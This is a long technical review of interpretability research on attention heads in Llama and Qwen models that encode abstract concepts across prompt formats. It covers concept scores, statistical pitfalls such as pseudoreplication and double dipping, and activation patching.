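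Some philosophers hold a view called holism, on which what a system represents consists entirely in how its internal states relate to each other, so describing the geometry already describes the representation. Dujmović and colleagues reply that most neuroscientists and psychologists want to know which properties of the world a state depends on, which geometry does not determine. The same objection applies to attention heads. Concluding that a head represents antonymy requires evidence that the antonym relation produces the cluster of antonym prompts, not just that the cluster exists.

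Geometry is enough for some purposes. A monitor could store a head's outputs for known examples of a concept and flag any new prompt whose output lies at a small angle to them. It would use the same angles as the concept score, and would not require the model to use the concept in its answers. But it could fail if later training changed the angles without changing the model's behaviour. Braun and colleagues simulated an extreme form of this by letting a linear network's weights drift at random while the function it computed stayed the same. A decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start quickly became inaccurate.

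## Ranking thousands of heads and judging uncertainty

After scoring every head, researchers rank them and keep the top few. In Llama 3.1 70B, that means choosing a handful from 5,120 heads. They need a rule for how many to keep and a way to tell how much the ranking depends on the particular prompts, concepts and formats they used.

### Choosing how many heads to keep

Opiełka and colleagues (2025) built each concept vector from the three highest-scoring heads. They built function vectors from 20 heads in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 100 in the 70-billion-parameter one, and acknowledged that the choice of 100 could seem "somewhat arbitrary".

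In February 2026, Opiełka and colleagues instead searched for the number of heads, K, that gave the best steering. They tried values of K from 1 to 50 and five multipliers for the strength of the added vector. For each model, they ran the search on antonym prompts and kept the combination with the largest average effect across the three formats.

The best K was one for the smaller Llama model, three for the smaller Qwen model, and five for both larger models. The best multiplier was 15 for the larger Qwen model and 10 for the other three.

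K is therefore a setting for steering, not an estimate of how many heads encode concepts. A sixth head might encode concepts as well as the fifth and still weaken the steering, for instance if its output vector is long and points partly in an unhelpful direction. The paper also doesn't use these values throughout. Its similarity matrices for the two Qwen models come from one head and two heads, and two was not among the values searched. Opiełka and colleagues compare concept and format scores at several values of K, which is more informative because readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the cut-off.

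The scores have no obvious cut-off. Pinier and colleagues describe them as continuous rankings of every head, so a "top-k" set is the first k heads on the list. They used 150 heads in one analysis, and in their ablations they removed progressively more heads, from the first one to all 5,120. A cut-off is easier to justify for activation patching, where most heads have an effect close to zero and a few have a large one.

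Suppose the fifth-ranked head scores 0.512 and the sixth 0.509. Whether to include the fifth in the set but not the sixth depends on how much these scores would change with different prompts.

### Why the usual p-value is invalid

Statistical software normally reports a p-value with a Spearman correlation. The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least as large if the two lists were unrelated. The usual formula for it assumes that the entries in each list are independent. With 550,725 pairs of prompts, any concept score above 0.0026 would be significant at the 5% level under this formula.

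But those pairs come from only 1,050 prompts, and each prompt appears in 1,049 of them, so one oddly worded prompt can lower all of its similarities. The similarities also constrain one another. If prompts A and B have a cosine similarity of 0.95, and so do B and C, then A and C must have a similarity of at least 0.805. In *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies*, Lazic (2010) calls treating dependent observations as independent "pseudoreplication". Lazic found it in 12% of the papers in one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and suspected it in another 36%.

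An artificial example shows how much this can matter when there are thousands of heads. Suppose a head outputs 1 for a random half of the prompts and −1 for the other half, regardless of concept. Its score depends only on how unevenly the 1s happen to fall across the seven concepts. The formula predicts the typical size of these chance scores almost exactly, but large scores are much more common than it predicts. It gives a score of 0.0058 or higher a probability of about 1 in 100,000, but the true probability is about 1 in 500. Among 5,120 independent heads of this kind, about ten would exceed 0.0058, a threshold that should produce any false positives in only one search out of twenty.

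The formula also gives a poor margin of error for heads that do encode concepts, because the precision of their scores depends on the number of prompts rather than the number of pairs. Using four times as many prompts would roughly halve the actual error, but it would produce sixteen times as many pairs, so the error estimated by the formula would fall to a quarter.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test measures what chance can produce instead of relying on the formula. For a search over many heads, it works like this:

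1. Shuffle the concept labels among the prompts and rebuild the design matrix.
2. Score every head against the new matrix, using the same shuffle for all of them.
3. Record the highest score.
4. Repeat, say, 999 times.

A head passes at the 5% level if its real score is higher than 95% of the recorded maximums. Shuffling changes only the design matrix, so the model doesn't have to run again.

Recording the highest score across all heads after each shuffle corrects for multiple comparisons. If researchers instead tested each head separately at the 5% level, about 256 of 5,120 heads would pass even if none encoded the concept. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) apply the same idea to the best match between the layers of two networks in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. In simulations with unrelated networks, the best match looked stronger when more layers were compared. Correcting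 each comparison separately did not remove this inflation, but repeating the search for the maximum after every shuffle did. Applying the same shuffle to all layers or heads preserves the correlations between them.

The result depends on what the researcher shuffles. Moving labels freely between single prompts tests whether a head's output is related to the concept at all. The "format-bound" head described earlier, whose clusters for each concept are unrelated from one format to the next, would pass easily, because it scores about 0.20 and free shuffling rarely produces a score above 0.01. *Statistical inference on representational geometries* warns that most hypotheses should beat chance, and that doing so gives little support to any particular hypothesis.

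Gröger and colleagues note that grouped data need restricted shuffles that preserve the grouping. *The Platonic Brain* (2026) uses a restricted shuffle for EEG recordings, where order in time matters. It shifts one whole series against the other, wrapping the end round to the beginning, rather than scrambling the time windows.

For concept scores, the natural groups are the 21 datasets. A researcher can keep the 50 prompts of each dataset together and shuffle the concept names within each format. After a shuffle, English antonyms, French plurals and multiple-choice synonyms might count as one concept. Pairs within a format keep their original values in the design matrix, so the test depends only on whether the concepts match across formats. With seven concepts and three formats, there are 25,401,600 distinct ways to match the concepts across formats.

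This test is much harder to pass. The format-bound head correctly fails it, because its score of 0.20 is typical of its shuffled scores. Luck also becomes a serious problem, because the result now depends on the directions of 21 clusters rather than on 1,050 prompts. If a head's clusters point in random directions, its score has a standard deviation of about 0.05. If all 5,120 heads were independent and format-bound, the best would score about 0.40, two-thirds of the highest possible score. This figure is only an illustration, since real heads are neither independent nor all format-bound, but a score that could not arise by chance under free shuffling might still be luck.

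Comparing the best heads of different models is also difficult when the models have different numbers of heads. Llama 3.1 70B has five times as many heads as the 8B model, which has 1,024, so it has five times as many chances to produce a high score by luck. Subtracting a chance threshold from each model's best score does not necessarily make the comparison fair. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) shows that this correction can reverse a trend with model size if the threshold rises faster than the best score.

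### New prompts, new concepts and new formats

To estimate a score's margin of error, which a permutation test does not give, Schütt and colleagues recommend a bootstrap over conditions (usually images in their experiments, prompts here). The researcher draws a new set of prompts from the existing one with replacement, so some prompts appear more than once and others not at all. Each dataset would contribute 50 draws to keep the design balanced. The researcher then recomputes the score, leaving out any cell that compares a prompt with its own copy. After many repetitions, the standard deviation of the results estimates how much the score would vary with new prompts.

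In Schütt and colleagues' simulations, this estimate was accurate with about 40 conditions or more and too cautious with fewer. The same procedure can show whether a cut-off is stable. If the fifth head makes the top five in 95% of the resampled rankings, its place is fairly secure, but at 55% the cut-off does little to separate it from the sixth. Opiełka and colleagues made a simpler check of this kind for activation patching. Two datasets gave anomalous values in Qwen 2.5 72B, and leaving them out did not change the top five heads.

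Resampling prompts shows only what would happen with more prompts of the same kind. The 50 English antonym prompts all illustrate one concept in one format, so even with 500 of them we would not know whether a head also encodes "part and whole" or responds the same way to a table as to a list.

Whether this matters depends on the claim. Schütt and colleagues give the example of a study of how the brain represents finger movements, which included all five fingers and so had no others to generalise to. Generalisation is also unnecessary for a claim about just these seven relations in these three formats, but it is necessary for a claim that some heads encode concepts independently of format, where the sample is seven concepts and three formats.

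Testing more models does not make up for having few concepts. Schütt and colleagues simulated two hypotheses that were equally accurate over 1,000 conditions, then compared them on a smaller sample of those conditions. Tests that allowed only for differences between subjects found a false difference in up to 60% of cases. Adding subjects made this worse because it made the estimate more precise for the same unrepresentative conditions. In research on attention heads, models take the place of subjects. Pinier and colleagues calculated error bands by resampling their 17 models, but every model received the same eight patterns. They also caution that related models are not independent samples.

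Bootstrapping the concepts would be unreliable with only seven, since an average resample would contain fewer than five distinct concepts. It would be better to hold out one concept at a time. Researchers could rank the heads using the other six, keep the top five heads, and check whether those heads' outputs for the held-out concept are more similar to each other across formats than to their outputs for other concepts. Repeating this seven times would test each concept once.

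Researchers could hold out a format in the same way. They could rank the heads using only the English and foreign-language lists, then test whether multiple-choice antonyms are closer to antonym lists than to plural lists. A good result would be stronger evidence of independence from format than a high score over all three formats, because the multiple-choice format would not have been used to choose the heads.

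The closest any of these studies comes to testing a held-out concept is in 2025 work by Opiełka and colleagues. They chose heads by their scores on translation, antonym and category, then examined the same heads' outputs for "previous" and "next", which did not form consistent clusters. This is only weak evidence against a general mechanism for concepts, because the versions of those two tasks may not share a concept.

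### Choosing and testing on the same prompts

*Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* defines circular analysis as selecting features of the data after the fact, in a way that distorts the later statistical test. It is also called "double dipping", because researchers use the same data to choose what to test and to test it. In one of the paper's examples, a population of neurons shows no overall change after a manipulation. The researchers then divide the neurons by their earlier activity and find that the quiet ones became more active. Some of those neurons were quiet only by chance, so their activity would have risen without the manipulation.

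Noise can also make high-scoring heads look better than they are. Suppose that 100 heads each have a true concept score of 0.40, and that their measured scores vary with the choice of prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.02. The highest measured score will be about 0.45, but the head that received it will average 0.40 on new prompts.

Opiełka and colleagues describe no separate prompts for choosing heads and for reporting the concept scores of the resulting vectors. Their finding that concept vectors have higher concept scores than function vectors is therefore partly a product of the selection, since they chose the heads in concept vectors, but not those in function vectors, by that score. Their finding that concept vectors have lower question-type scores is better evidence, because they did not choose heads by that score.

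The same heads would probably score only slightly lower on new prompts, since 50 prompts per dataset should keep the noise from prompt choice low. Their scores could drop much more on new concepts. In the example with 5,120 format-bound heads, the top-scoring head scores 0.40 on the seven concepts used to choose it and would average 0.20 on seven new ones.

The steering experiments used different prompts from those that supplied the vectors, so they avoid the most direct form of the problem. But K and the multiplier were chosen using antonym prompts, and antonym is also one of the seven concepts in the steering results. The results for the other six concepts are a fairer test of those two settings, although all seven concepts were used to choose the heads.

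In the September 2026 study, Pinier and colleagues scored heads on 1,200 items and measured the effect of removing them on 200 separately generated English multiple-choice items. A head could not appear important in the removal test merely because of a chance feature of the scoring items. However, both sets use the same eight patterns, so using separate items guards against chance effects of particular words but not of particular patterns.

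### Heads that encode a single concept

A global concept score rewards heads that separate all the concepts at once, so it may miss heads that specialise in one concept. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest scoring each concept separately.

The effect can be large. Suppose a head recognises antonyms perfectly in every format, but its outputs for all other prompts are unrelated to one another. Only 11,175 of the 78,225 same-concept pairs in the February 2026 set are pairs of antonym prompts, so the head's AUC is 0.57 and its concept score is 0.09. That is one-seventh of the highest possible score and less than half the score of the format-bound head, which has no format-independent concept. If the head instead gave the same output for every prompt that isn't about antonyms, it would score 0.17, still less than the format-bound head.

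A score for antonyms alone could use only pairs of prompts that are in different formats and include at least one antonym prompt. Both prompts are about antonyms in 7,500 of these pairs, and only one is in the other 90,000. The AUC is then the chance that a random pair from the first group is more similar than a random pair from the second. It would be 1 for either version of the antonym head and would average about 0.5 for the format-bound head.

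Seven scores per head would also distinguish a head that separates every concept moderately well from one that separates three concepts perfectly. Both can have the same middling global score, but only the first is a good candidate for a general concept vector. A specialised head might be better for a monitor that has to detect one particular concept, but the global ranking would probably leave it out.

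Scoring each concept separately makes the search larger and leaves less evidence behind each result. In Llama 3.1 70B there would be 35,840 combinations of head and concept. Each score would depend on whether three datasets match, and the English antonyms can be matched with one of seven foreign-language datasets and one of seven multiple-choice datasets in only 49 ways. Shuffling whole datasets therefore could not give even a perfect antonym head a p-value below 1/49, or about 0.02, which is far too weak for a search of that size. Each added format would multiply the number of possible matches by seven. With the current prompts, a per-concept score can suggest which heads to examine, but researchers would need new formats or an intervention on the model to confirm that a head is specialised.

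## What the highest-scoring heads encode

### Three verbal concepts

In the 2025 study of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, the best score for the three verbal concepts (translation, antonym and category) was 0.75 out of a possible 0.816. Opiełka and colleagues then built concept vectors from the top three heads and compared them between prompts with the same concept. The mean cosine similarity was 0.8 for prompts in different languages and 0.7 when one prompt was open-ended and the other multiple-choice, both below the 1 that strict conceptual invariance would require.

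A similarity of 0.7 could mean that most of the vector stays the same when the format changes. If two equally long vectors consist of a shared part and remainders at right angles to it and to each other, the shared part has 70% of the squared length. But that part would include anything common to all the prompts, so the 0.7 has to be compared with the similarity between different concepts. Opiełka and colleagues say this similarity is lower, and their matrices show clear blocks for each concept, but they give no average for it.

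The blocks in the matrix depend on how many examples the prompt contains. With one example, the 70B model's concept vectors grouped prompts by surface features. The largest change came with the second example, after which the matrix looked much like the one for five. Concept scores and accuracy rose together up to about five examples and then levelled off. Opiełka and colleagues take this as a sign that forming a consistent representation is linked to doing the task well.

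Averaging over the examples could produce a similar curve, also steepest at the start. Suppose each example contributes the same concept signal plus independent noise as large as the signal. Two prompts with $N$ examples each would then have a typical similarity of $N/(N+1)$, which is 0.50 for one example, 0.67 for two and 0.83 for five. A head that averaged the typical vocabulary of the answers would improve in the same way, so the rise does not show that the head encodes the relation between inputs and outputs.

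### The right concept with a wrong answer

Opiełka and colleagues also split 300 open-ended prompts into 168 that the model answered correctly and 132 that it did not. The concept vectors could show the right concept whether or not the model answered correctly. (The model got more than 90% of the multiple-choice prompts right, which left too few errors for a comparison.) They call the vectors "feature detectors", meaning that the model identifies the concept in its early-to-middle layers but may not use it in later ones.

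Some of the 132 answers may have been reasonable, because the scoring accepts only one target word and "salty" has several plausible opposites, including "sweet", "fresh" and "bland". A model that gives a different antonym has still inferred the concept correctly, so its concept vector should look normal. Opiełka and colleagues acknowledge that ambiguous answers could explain some errors. Looking only at answers that belong to a different task, such as a translation in place of an antonym, would be more informative.

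Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found another set of heads whose activity differed between right and wrong answers. They used the "logit lens", which converts an internal vector into the words it would favour if it were the model's final state. For antonym prompts, some heads in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct produced words like "opposite" and "reverse", which describe the task rather than answer it. Prompts that led to correct answers activated more of these heads, and the heads' output vectors were longer on average. Both measures also increased with the number of examples in the prompt.

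These findings are compatible with the 2025 result. A concept vector could point in the right direction but be too short to affect the answer, and cosine similarity does not measure length. Comparing the lengths of the concept heads' outputs on right and wrong answers would test this.

Other errors occur because the model infers the wrong task. Yang and colleagues gave the model "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", where the intended relation is product to producer. The second example also fits "product to country", and the model answered "America" instead of "Dodge". Ambiguous examples like this weakened the heads for the intended task and strengthened those for the competing one.

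### Seven concepts in four models

The February 2026 study by Opiełka and colleagues covered seven concepts in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B and 72B. In Llama 3.1 70B, concept vectors from the top five heads clustered by concept across all three formats, while function vectors, also from five heads, clustered by question type. The contrast held in all four models.

Within a question type, function vectors had a mean similarity of 0.90, so they were nearly identical even for different concepts. Concept vectors averaged 0.55, which is still fairly high. Only 14% of pairs with the same question type share a concept. If 0.55 is the average over all pairs with the same question type, those with different concepts must average at least 0.48, even if every same-concept pair has a similarity of 1.

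Part of that similarity may come from a component common to all prompts, which would not be evidence about format. But such a component could not produce the faint blocks for question type that also appear in the matrix for concept vectors. Opiełka and colleagues conclude that concept vectors retain some format information.

They describe the two kinds of vector as different levels of abstraction. A function vector represents something like "antonym in multiple-choice format", and a concept vector represents "antonym". They also found that the two vectors are perpendicular even when both come from the same format, and suggest that the model keeps abstract and format-specific information in separate subspaces. This is weak evidence for separate subspaces, because two random directions in the 8,192-dimensional residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.01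 in magnitude, so the outputs of unrelated heads would be nearly perpendicular anyway.

The heads encoded some concepts more consistently than others. Opiełka and colleagues suggest that how often a concept appears in the training data might explain this, because earlier work found that simple linear methods decode a relation more successfully when it is common in that data.

### Where the heads are

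The heads that encode verbal concepts are mostly in the first half of the network. In 2025, adding concept vectors to the residual stream worked best at layer 14 of 32 in the 8B model and layer 31 of 80 in the 70B model, roughly where the high-scoring heads appear. Heads that encode question type, or whether the answer is already in the prompt, come earlier. Heads that encode the language or type of the answer come late. This order would fit a model that processes the layout first, then the relation, and then the form of the answer, but the scores alone can't show that each stage uses the output of the one before.

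The highest-scoring heads are in similar locations for the sequence task, which tests a very different kind of concept. Pinier and colleagues found that the 150 highest-scoring heads for abstract patterns such as ABBAABBA in Llama 3.1 70B lie in layers 22 to 39, with a median of 33. The studies do not compare their lists of heads, so it is unclear whether the same heads encode antonyms and sequence patterns.

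Pinier and colleagues also found that, across all 5,120 heads, those that attend to repeated elements of a sequence tended to have higher concept scores (a correlation of 0.45). Yet only nine of the top 150 concept heads were among the 130 heads that attended most to repeated elements. Both sets lie within layers 16 to 39, and choosing them at random from the 1,536 heads in those layers would give an overlap of about 13. The correlation may therefore mostly reflect depth, with heads in the middle layers scoring higher on both measures.

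Concept heads and the heads that activation patching selects occupy similar layers. In results from February 2026, the average concept score and the average patching effect varied similarly across layers, although the top heads by each measure were almost entirely different. Two heads that patching repeatedly selects in the 70B model, in layers 31 and 35, are within the range of layers where Pinier and colleagues found concept heads.

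### "Previous" and "next"

No head in the 2025 study scored above 0.16 for the two relations that Opiełka and colleagues call abstract. The 70B model still answered 98% of the list items correctly (Monday → Tuesday) and 62% of the items that required finding the letter or word next to an asterisk. Concept vectors built from the verbal heads grouped these prompts by whether they used familiar lists, letters or words.

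Opiełka and colleagues conclude that the model solves these tasks without a shared representation of "previous" or "next", and that this limits how well it generalises. They tested generalisation with letter-string puzzles, in which "abc" changes to "abd" and the model must change "ghi" in the same way. The prompt states the order of the alphabet, which may be scrambled. They analysed only "next" because accuracy on "previous" was close to zero. Llama 3.1 70B got 35% right with the normal alphabet, 10% after two permutations, 5% after five and none after ten or twenty. With an alphabet of symbols it got 15%, where chance was 10%.

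The concept vectors formed a separate cluster for each task. If the model had a common representation of ordered lists, similarity to the familiar lists should have declined gradually as the alphabet became more scrambled, but it didn't. This is consistent with the proposed explanation that the model made errors because it lacked such a representation, but it doesn't show that the lack caused them. There were only 20 prompts per alphabet, each with a single worked example, and the model failed most of them even when the alphabet was in its normal order.

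A model can continue familiar lists accurately without a general concept of "next". *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) describes "successor heads", which attend to the current item in a list and convert it into the following one. Three models with about one billion active parameters continued lists of days, months and numbers correctly 76% to 81% of the time. In two of them, the top candidates for successor heads gave at least 78% of their attention to the current item. Such a head could turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but wouldn't help find the letter after an asterisk.

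However, the list prompts require a choice of direction. "Tuesday" could lead to "Monday" or "Wednesday", and only the examples show which is right. The model is 98% accurate, so it must have information about direction at the last token. It is unclear whether the model uses the same information for lists and asterisks and, if so, whether a concept score would detect it.

The 300 prompts for these concepts come in three versions: lists, letters and words. To calculate what the score could detect, suppose that a head's outputs differ mainly by version. They also differ by direction, less than by version but more than individual prompts vary. If the direction signal is the same in all three versions, this is the format-dominated head described earlier, with version in place of format. Its AUC is again 0.776, which corresponds to a concept score of 0.48 for these prompts. The same calculation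 gives lower scores for other kinds of head.

| Direction signal in the head | Concept score |
|---|---|
| Shared by lists, letters and words | 0.48 |
| Shared by letters and words, different for lists | 0.22 |
| Different in each version | 0.09 |

The highest observed score, 0.16, is too low for any head to have a clear signal shared by all three versions, or even by just the letter and word versions. The letter and word versions are the same task with different tokens, so the second result holds even if lists and asterisks involve different concepts. The scores therefore support Opiełka and colleagues on a narrower claim, that no single head has a clear linear signal for direction that carries over between versions.

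A weak signal could still exist. The model got 38% of the asterisk items wrong, so it may have failed to infer the direction in many of them. The signal could also be spread thinly over many heads, or be smaller than the variation between prompts. *The imposters among us*, an undated forum post, describes a small but real difference between related tasks, using function vectors in Llama 3.2 3B for moving a month forward by 0 to 11 places. A component common to all the shifts made up 80% to 95% of the vectors, with the size of the shift as a small correction. These corrections were 9 to 16 times larger than the noise, but each vector was an average over many prompts. A concept score compares single prompts, where the noise is much greater.

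Vectors extracted from prompts with only a few distinct months instead made the model name a neighbouring month regardless of the intended shift. In the most extreme case, it chose the month before and the month after about equally often. If a head encodes "adjacent item" without a direction, its outputs for "previous" and "next" will be similar, and its concept score will be near zero.

Opiełka and colleagues mention nonlinear representations as another possibility. For example, suppose a head outputs (1, 1) or (−1, −1) for "next" and (1, −1) or (−1, 1) for "previous". Two "next" outputs have a similarity of 1 or −1, and a "next" and a "previous" output have a similarity of 0. The concept score is about zero, and no linear classifier can separate the concepts. But multiplying the two numbers gives 1 for "next" and −1 for "previous", which a later multilayer perceptron could approximate.

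Some evidence suggests that models represent "next" in a shared way for lists. Yang and colleagues studied 17 tasks, including giving the next and the previous item, and looked for heads whose outputs decode to words such as "next" and "after". On average across the tasks, 73% of the heads they found for either written instructions or worked examples were found for both. Their criterion is much looser than a high concept score. A head qualifies if one of its top ten words matches the task in at least 10% of prompts, so a small component of its output is enough. They did not test tasks like the asterisk one.

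A classifier trained to detect direction in list prompts and tested on the asterisk prompts would test for a weak signal, especially if it used the outputs of many heads together. A nonlinear classifier would test the other possibility, but with only 300 prompts it could easily fit noise.

Abstractness alone does not explain the low scores, since heads encode the sequence patterns that Pinier and colleagues used. Those patterns are easier to detect in one respect, because the first seven elements are different for each of the eight patterns, so a head could identify the pattern from the query without using the worked examples. With a query such as "Tuesday", a head needs the worked examples to identify the direction.

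### Choosing heads by their effect first

Other researchers start with heads that affect the answer and use similarity matrices to see what they encode. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) did this in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using Llama 3 70B and sequences that follow an ABA or ABB rule. They used patching to find three groups of heads, which they interpret as converting tokens into abstract variables (A or B), predicting the next variable, and retrieving the token that corresponds to it. They then built prompts in which a token and its role in the rule varied independently. The matrices for the first two groups mostly showed blocks for the variables, with fainter diagonal lines linking identical tokens. The matrix for the third group mainly showed similarity between identical tokens.

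The second group was almost the same set of heads that form function vectors, with a correlation of 0.82 between the two causal scores. Function-vector heads therefore looked abstract in this study but tied to format in the work of Opiełka and colleagues. The results are compatible because Yang, Campbell and colleagues changed the tokens but kept a single prompt format, so their matrices show independence from particular tokens but not from format.

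*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) applies the same approach to small transformers trained from scratch. One task requires the model to link names to attributes. For example, the answer to "Alice friendly Bob tall Alice" is "friendly", though the actual prompts used arbitrary tokens. The model might solve this by giving each pair an abstract label, or "binding ID", and looking up the attribute with the same label as the queried name.

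To find heads that carry the label, Li and Webb copied a head's output from this prompt into a run on "Bob tall Alice friendly Alice". The answer to both prompts is "friendly". But if the copied output means "first pair", the model should answer "tall", because Bob's pair comes first in the second prompt. Two heads in the first layer had this effect. To find heads that carry the attribute itself, they copied outputs into a prompt with the attributes swapped, "Alice tall Bob friendly Alice", and checked whether the answer changed from "tall" to "friendly". The heads that changed the answer were spread over several later layers.

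A further test used 20 problems, each written in both orders but always asking about the same name. If a head encodes position, the similarity matrix of its outputs on these 40 prompts should have two blocks, one for each position of the queried pair. If it encodes tokens, the matrix should instead have a diagonal line linking the two versions of each problem. The first group of heads produced two strong blocks, while the second produced both blocks and a diagonal.

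The blocks are good evidence that the first group encodes position, since the queried name and the answer are the same in both versions of a problem. With only two pairs, though, an abstract label would produce the same pattern as a plain record of "first" or "second". The second group's matrix is harder to interpret because the two versions share all their tokens, so the diagonal doesn't show which token matters. Li and Webb also averaged the matrices over heads, so some heads may encode position and others tokens, with no single head encoding both.

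This approach starts with components known to matter instead of searching thousands of heads for a high similarity score. But it would miss heads that encode a concept consistently and have little effect on the answer, and many concept heads may be like this.

Li and Webb's training experiments are also relevant to "previous" and "next", because they show that a model can do a task well without representing it abstractly. In the ABA/ABB task, they swapped the model's average internal vectors for the two roles and counted how often its answer changed to fit the other rule. When models trained with a vocabulary of 50 tokens first reached 95% accuracy, the swap never produced this change. With 500 or more tokens, it almost always did. The small-vocabulary models had first learned a shortcut based on token statistics, and developed the abstract mechanism only after much more training.

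## Whether the highest-scoring heads drive the model's answers

A concept score is a correlation, so a head can score high even if the rest of the model doesn't use its output. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) warn against drawing causal conclusions from such evidence. For example, a classifier may predict from a layer's activations whether a model will refuse a request, even if that layer doesn't produce the refusal. To test for a causal role, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the answers change. They have done this with concept heads by copying a head's output into the model's run on a scrambled prompt, and by deleting heads while the model processes an intact prompt. The results of the two methods seem to conflict.

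### Patching one head at a time

Activation patching needs a clean prompt and a corrupted one. Opiełka and colleagues give this pair:

| Prompt | Examples | Query |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | hot → cold, big → small | clean → |
| Corrupted | house → cold, eagle → small | clean → |

The first prompt should lead to "dirty". In the second, the inputs no longer have anything to do with the outputs, so the model has little reason to answer "dirty". Testing a head takes four steps:

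1. Run the model on many clean antonym prompts and average the head's output at the last token.
2. Run the model on a corrupted prompt and record the probability of the right answer.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, replacing this one head's output at the last token with the average from step 1.
4. Subtract the first probability from the second.

If the probability of "dirty" rose from 2% to 10%, the head's effect on that prompt would be 0.08. In symbols, for head $h$, corrupted prompt $\tilde p$ and correct answer $y$,

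$$\text{CIE}(h, \tilde p) = P(y \mid \tilde p,\; a_h := \bar a_h) - P(y \mid \tilde p)$$

where $\bar a_h$ is the average clean output. CIE stands for causal indirect effect. The average indirect effect (AIE) is the mean over the corrupted prompts $\tilde P_d$ of each dataset $d$, and then over all the datasets $D$:

$$\text{AIE}(h) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} \frac{1}{|\tilde P_d|} \sum_{\tilde p \in \tilde P_d} \text{CIE}(h, \tilde p)$$

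Averaging over clean prompts removes most prompt-specific information, so the patched vector mainly carries what antonym prompts share.

### How far the two rankings overlap

Opiełka and colleagues ranked every head by AIE and again by concept score, then counted the heads near the top of both lists. Two random lists of $K$ heads from a model with $N$ heads would share $K^2/N$ heads on average.

| Model | Heads | Shared in top 5 | Top 20 | Top 50 | Top 100 | Expected by chance in top 100 |
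|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 0 | 1 | 12 | 28 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5,120 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 784 | 0 | 4 | 15 | 39 | 12.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 5,120 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 13 | 2.0 |

The top-five lists share no heads in any model, so the two criteria don't agree closely, but unrelated rankings would almost always give the same result. The top-100 lists are more informative. They mostly differ, but they share about three times as many heads as expected by chance in three of the models and nearly seven times as many in Qwen 2.5 72B. Even the overlap of 6 heads in Llama 3.1 70B would occur by chance only slightly more than 1% of the time.

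That calculation assumes both lists are random draws from the whole model. The two scores peak in similar layers, which raises the expected overlap. If both top-100 lists in the 70B model came from the same 20 of its 80 layers, random choice within those layers would give an expected overlap of 7.8, more than the 6 observed. In the 8B model, if both lists came from the same 10 of its 32 layers, the expected overlap would be 31, more than the 28 observed. So the extra overlap may only mean that both kinds of head are common in the middle of the network.

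Two scores can also be related even when their top-scoring heads don't overlap. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compares the heads that form function vectors with "induction heads", which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. In seven of 12 models, the top 2% by each measure had no heads in common, but the function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction. Computing concept heads' percentiles for patching effect would show whether their effects are just below the largest or no different from those of other heads.

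### Patching across formats

Ordinary patching takes a head's clean output from a prompt in the same format as the corrupted prompt, which could favour heads that carry format information. Opiełka and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in Llama 3.1 70B with clean outputs from prompts in a different format. A head that represents "antonym" identically in every format should do relatively well in this test.

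| Clean outputs from | Patched into | Largest AIE | Function-vector heads in top 5 | Concept heads in top 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English lists | Foreign-language lists | 0.22 | 4 | 0 |
| English lists | Multiple choice | 0.02 | 2 | 0 |
| Foreign-language lists | Multiple choice | 0.01 | 1 | 0 |
| Multiple choice | English lists | 0.23 | 3 | 0 |
| Foreign-language lists | English lists | 0.41 | 4 | 0 |
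| Multiple choice | Foreign-language lists | 0.12 | 4 | 0 |

No concept head reached the top five in any direction. The two directions that end in multiple choice are weak evidence, because hardly any head had an effect there. The other four are better evidence, because some heads did restore the answer across formats, and those were mostly the usual function-vector heads.

Patching in an output from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of the right word in an English list by 0.23 on average, which is surprising because function vectors from open-ended and multiple-choice prompts are nearly perpendicular. Part of the output therefore seems to remain usable when the format changes. The format-dominated head described earlier would behave this way, because later layers could still use its small concept component. But patching also overwrites the head's output on the scrambled prompt,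 and some of the gain could come from removing a misleading output. Patching in the head's average output for a different concept would test this.

### What a low patching effect rules out

In their 2025 study, Opiełka and colleagues noticed that many heads with high concept scores had low patching effects. They concluded that the information in these heads plays only a small role in predicting the next token. Their ICLR 2026 poster is titled "LLMs Develop Abstract Representations of Concepts But Don't Rely on Them?" The patching results don't settle that question. They show that restoring one concept head at the last token of a scrambled prompt does little to bring back the answer, but a model could still depend on such heads.

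As Heimersheim and Nanda explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying a clean activation into a corrupted run tests whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Removing it from a clean run tests whether it is necessary. The two tests can give opposite results, depending on how components combine. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) distinguishes three arrangements, and for two heads they work out like this:

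| How the heads combine | Restore one head in a corrupted run | Remove one head from a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| The model needs both (AND) | No effect | Answer lost |
| Either is enough (OR) | Answer restored | No effect |
| Their contributions add up (ADDER) | Partial gain | Partial loss |

If a concept head is part of an AND arrangement, where the answer depends on several components together, removing the head would change the answer but patching it alone would not. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds only to the two words together. On a prompt of random words, restoring only the head's activation has no effect because "Peace" is still missing, while restoring the neuron's is enough to produce "Prize".

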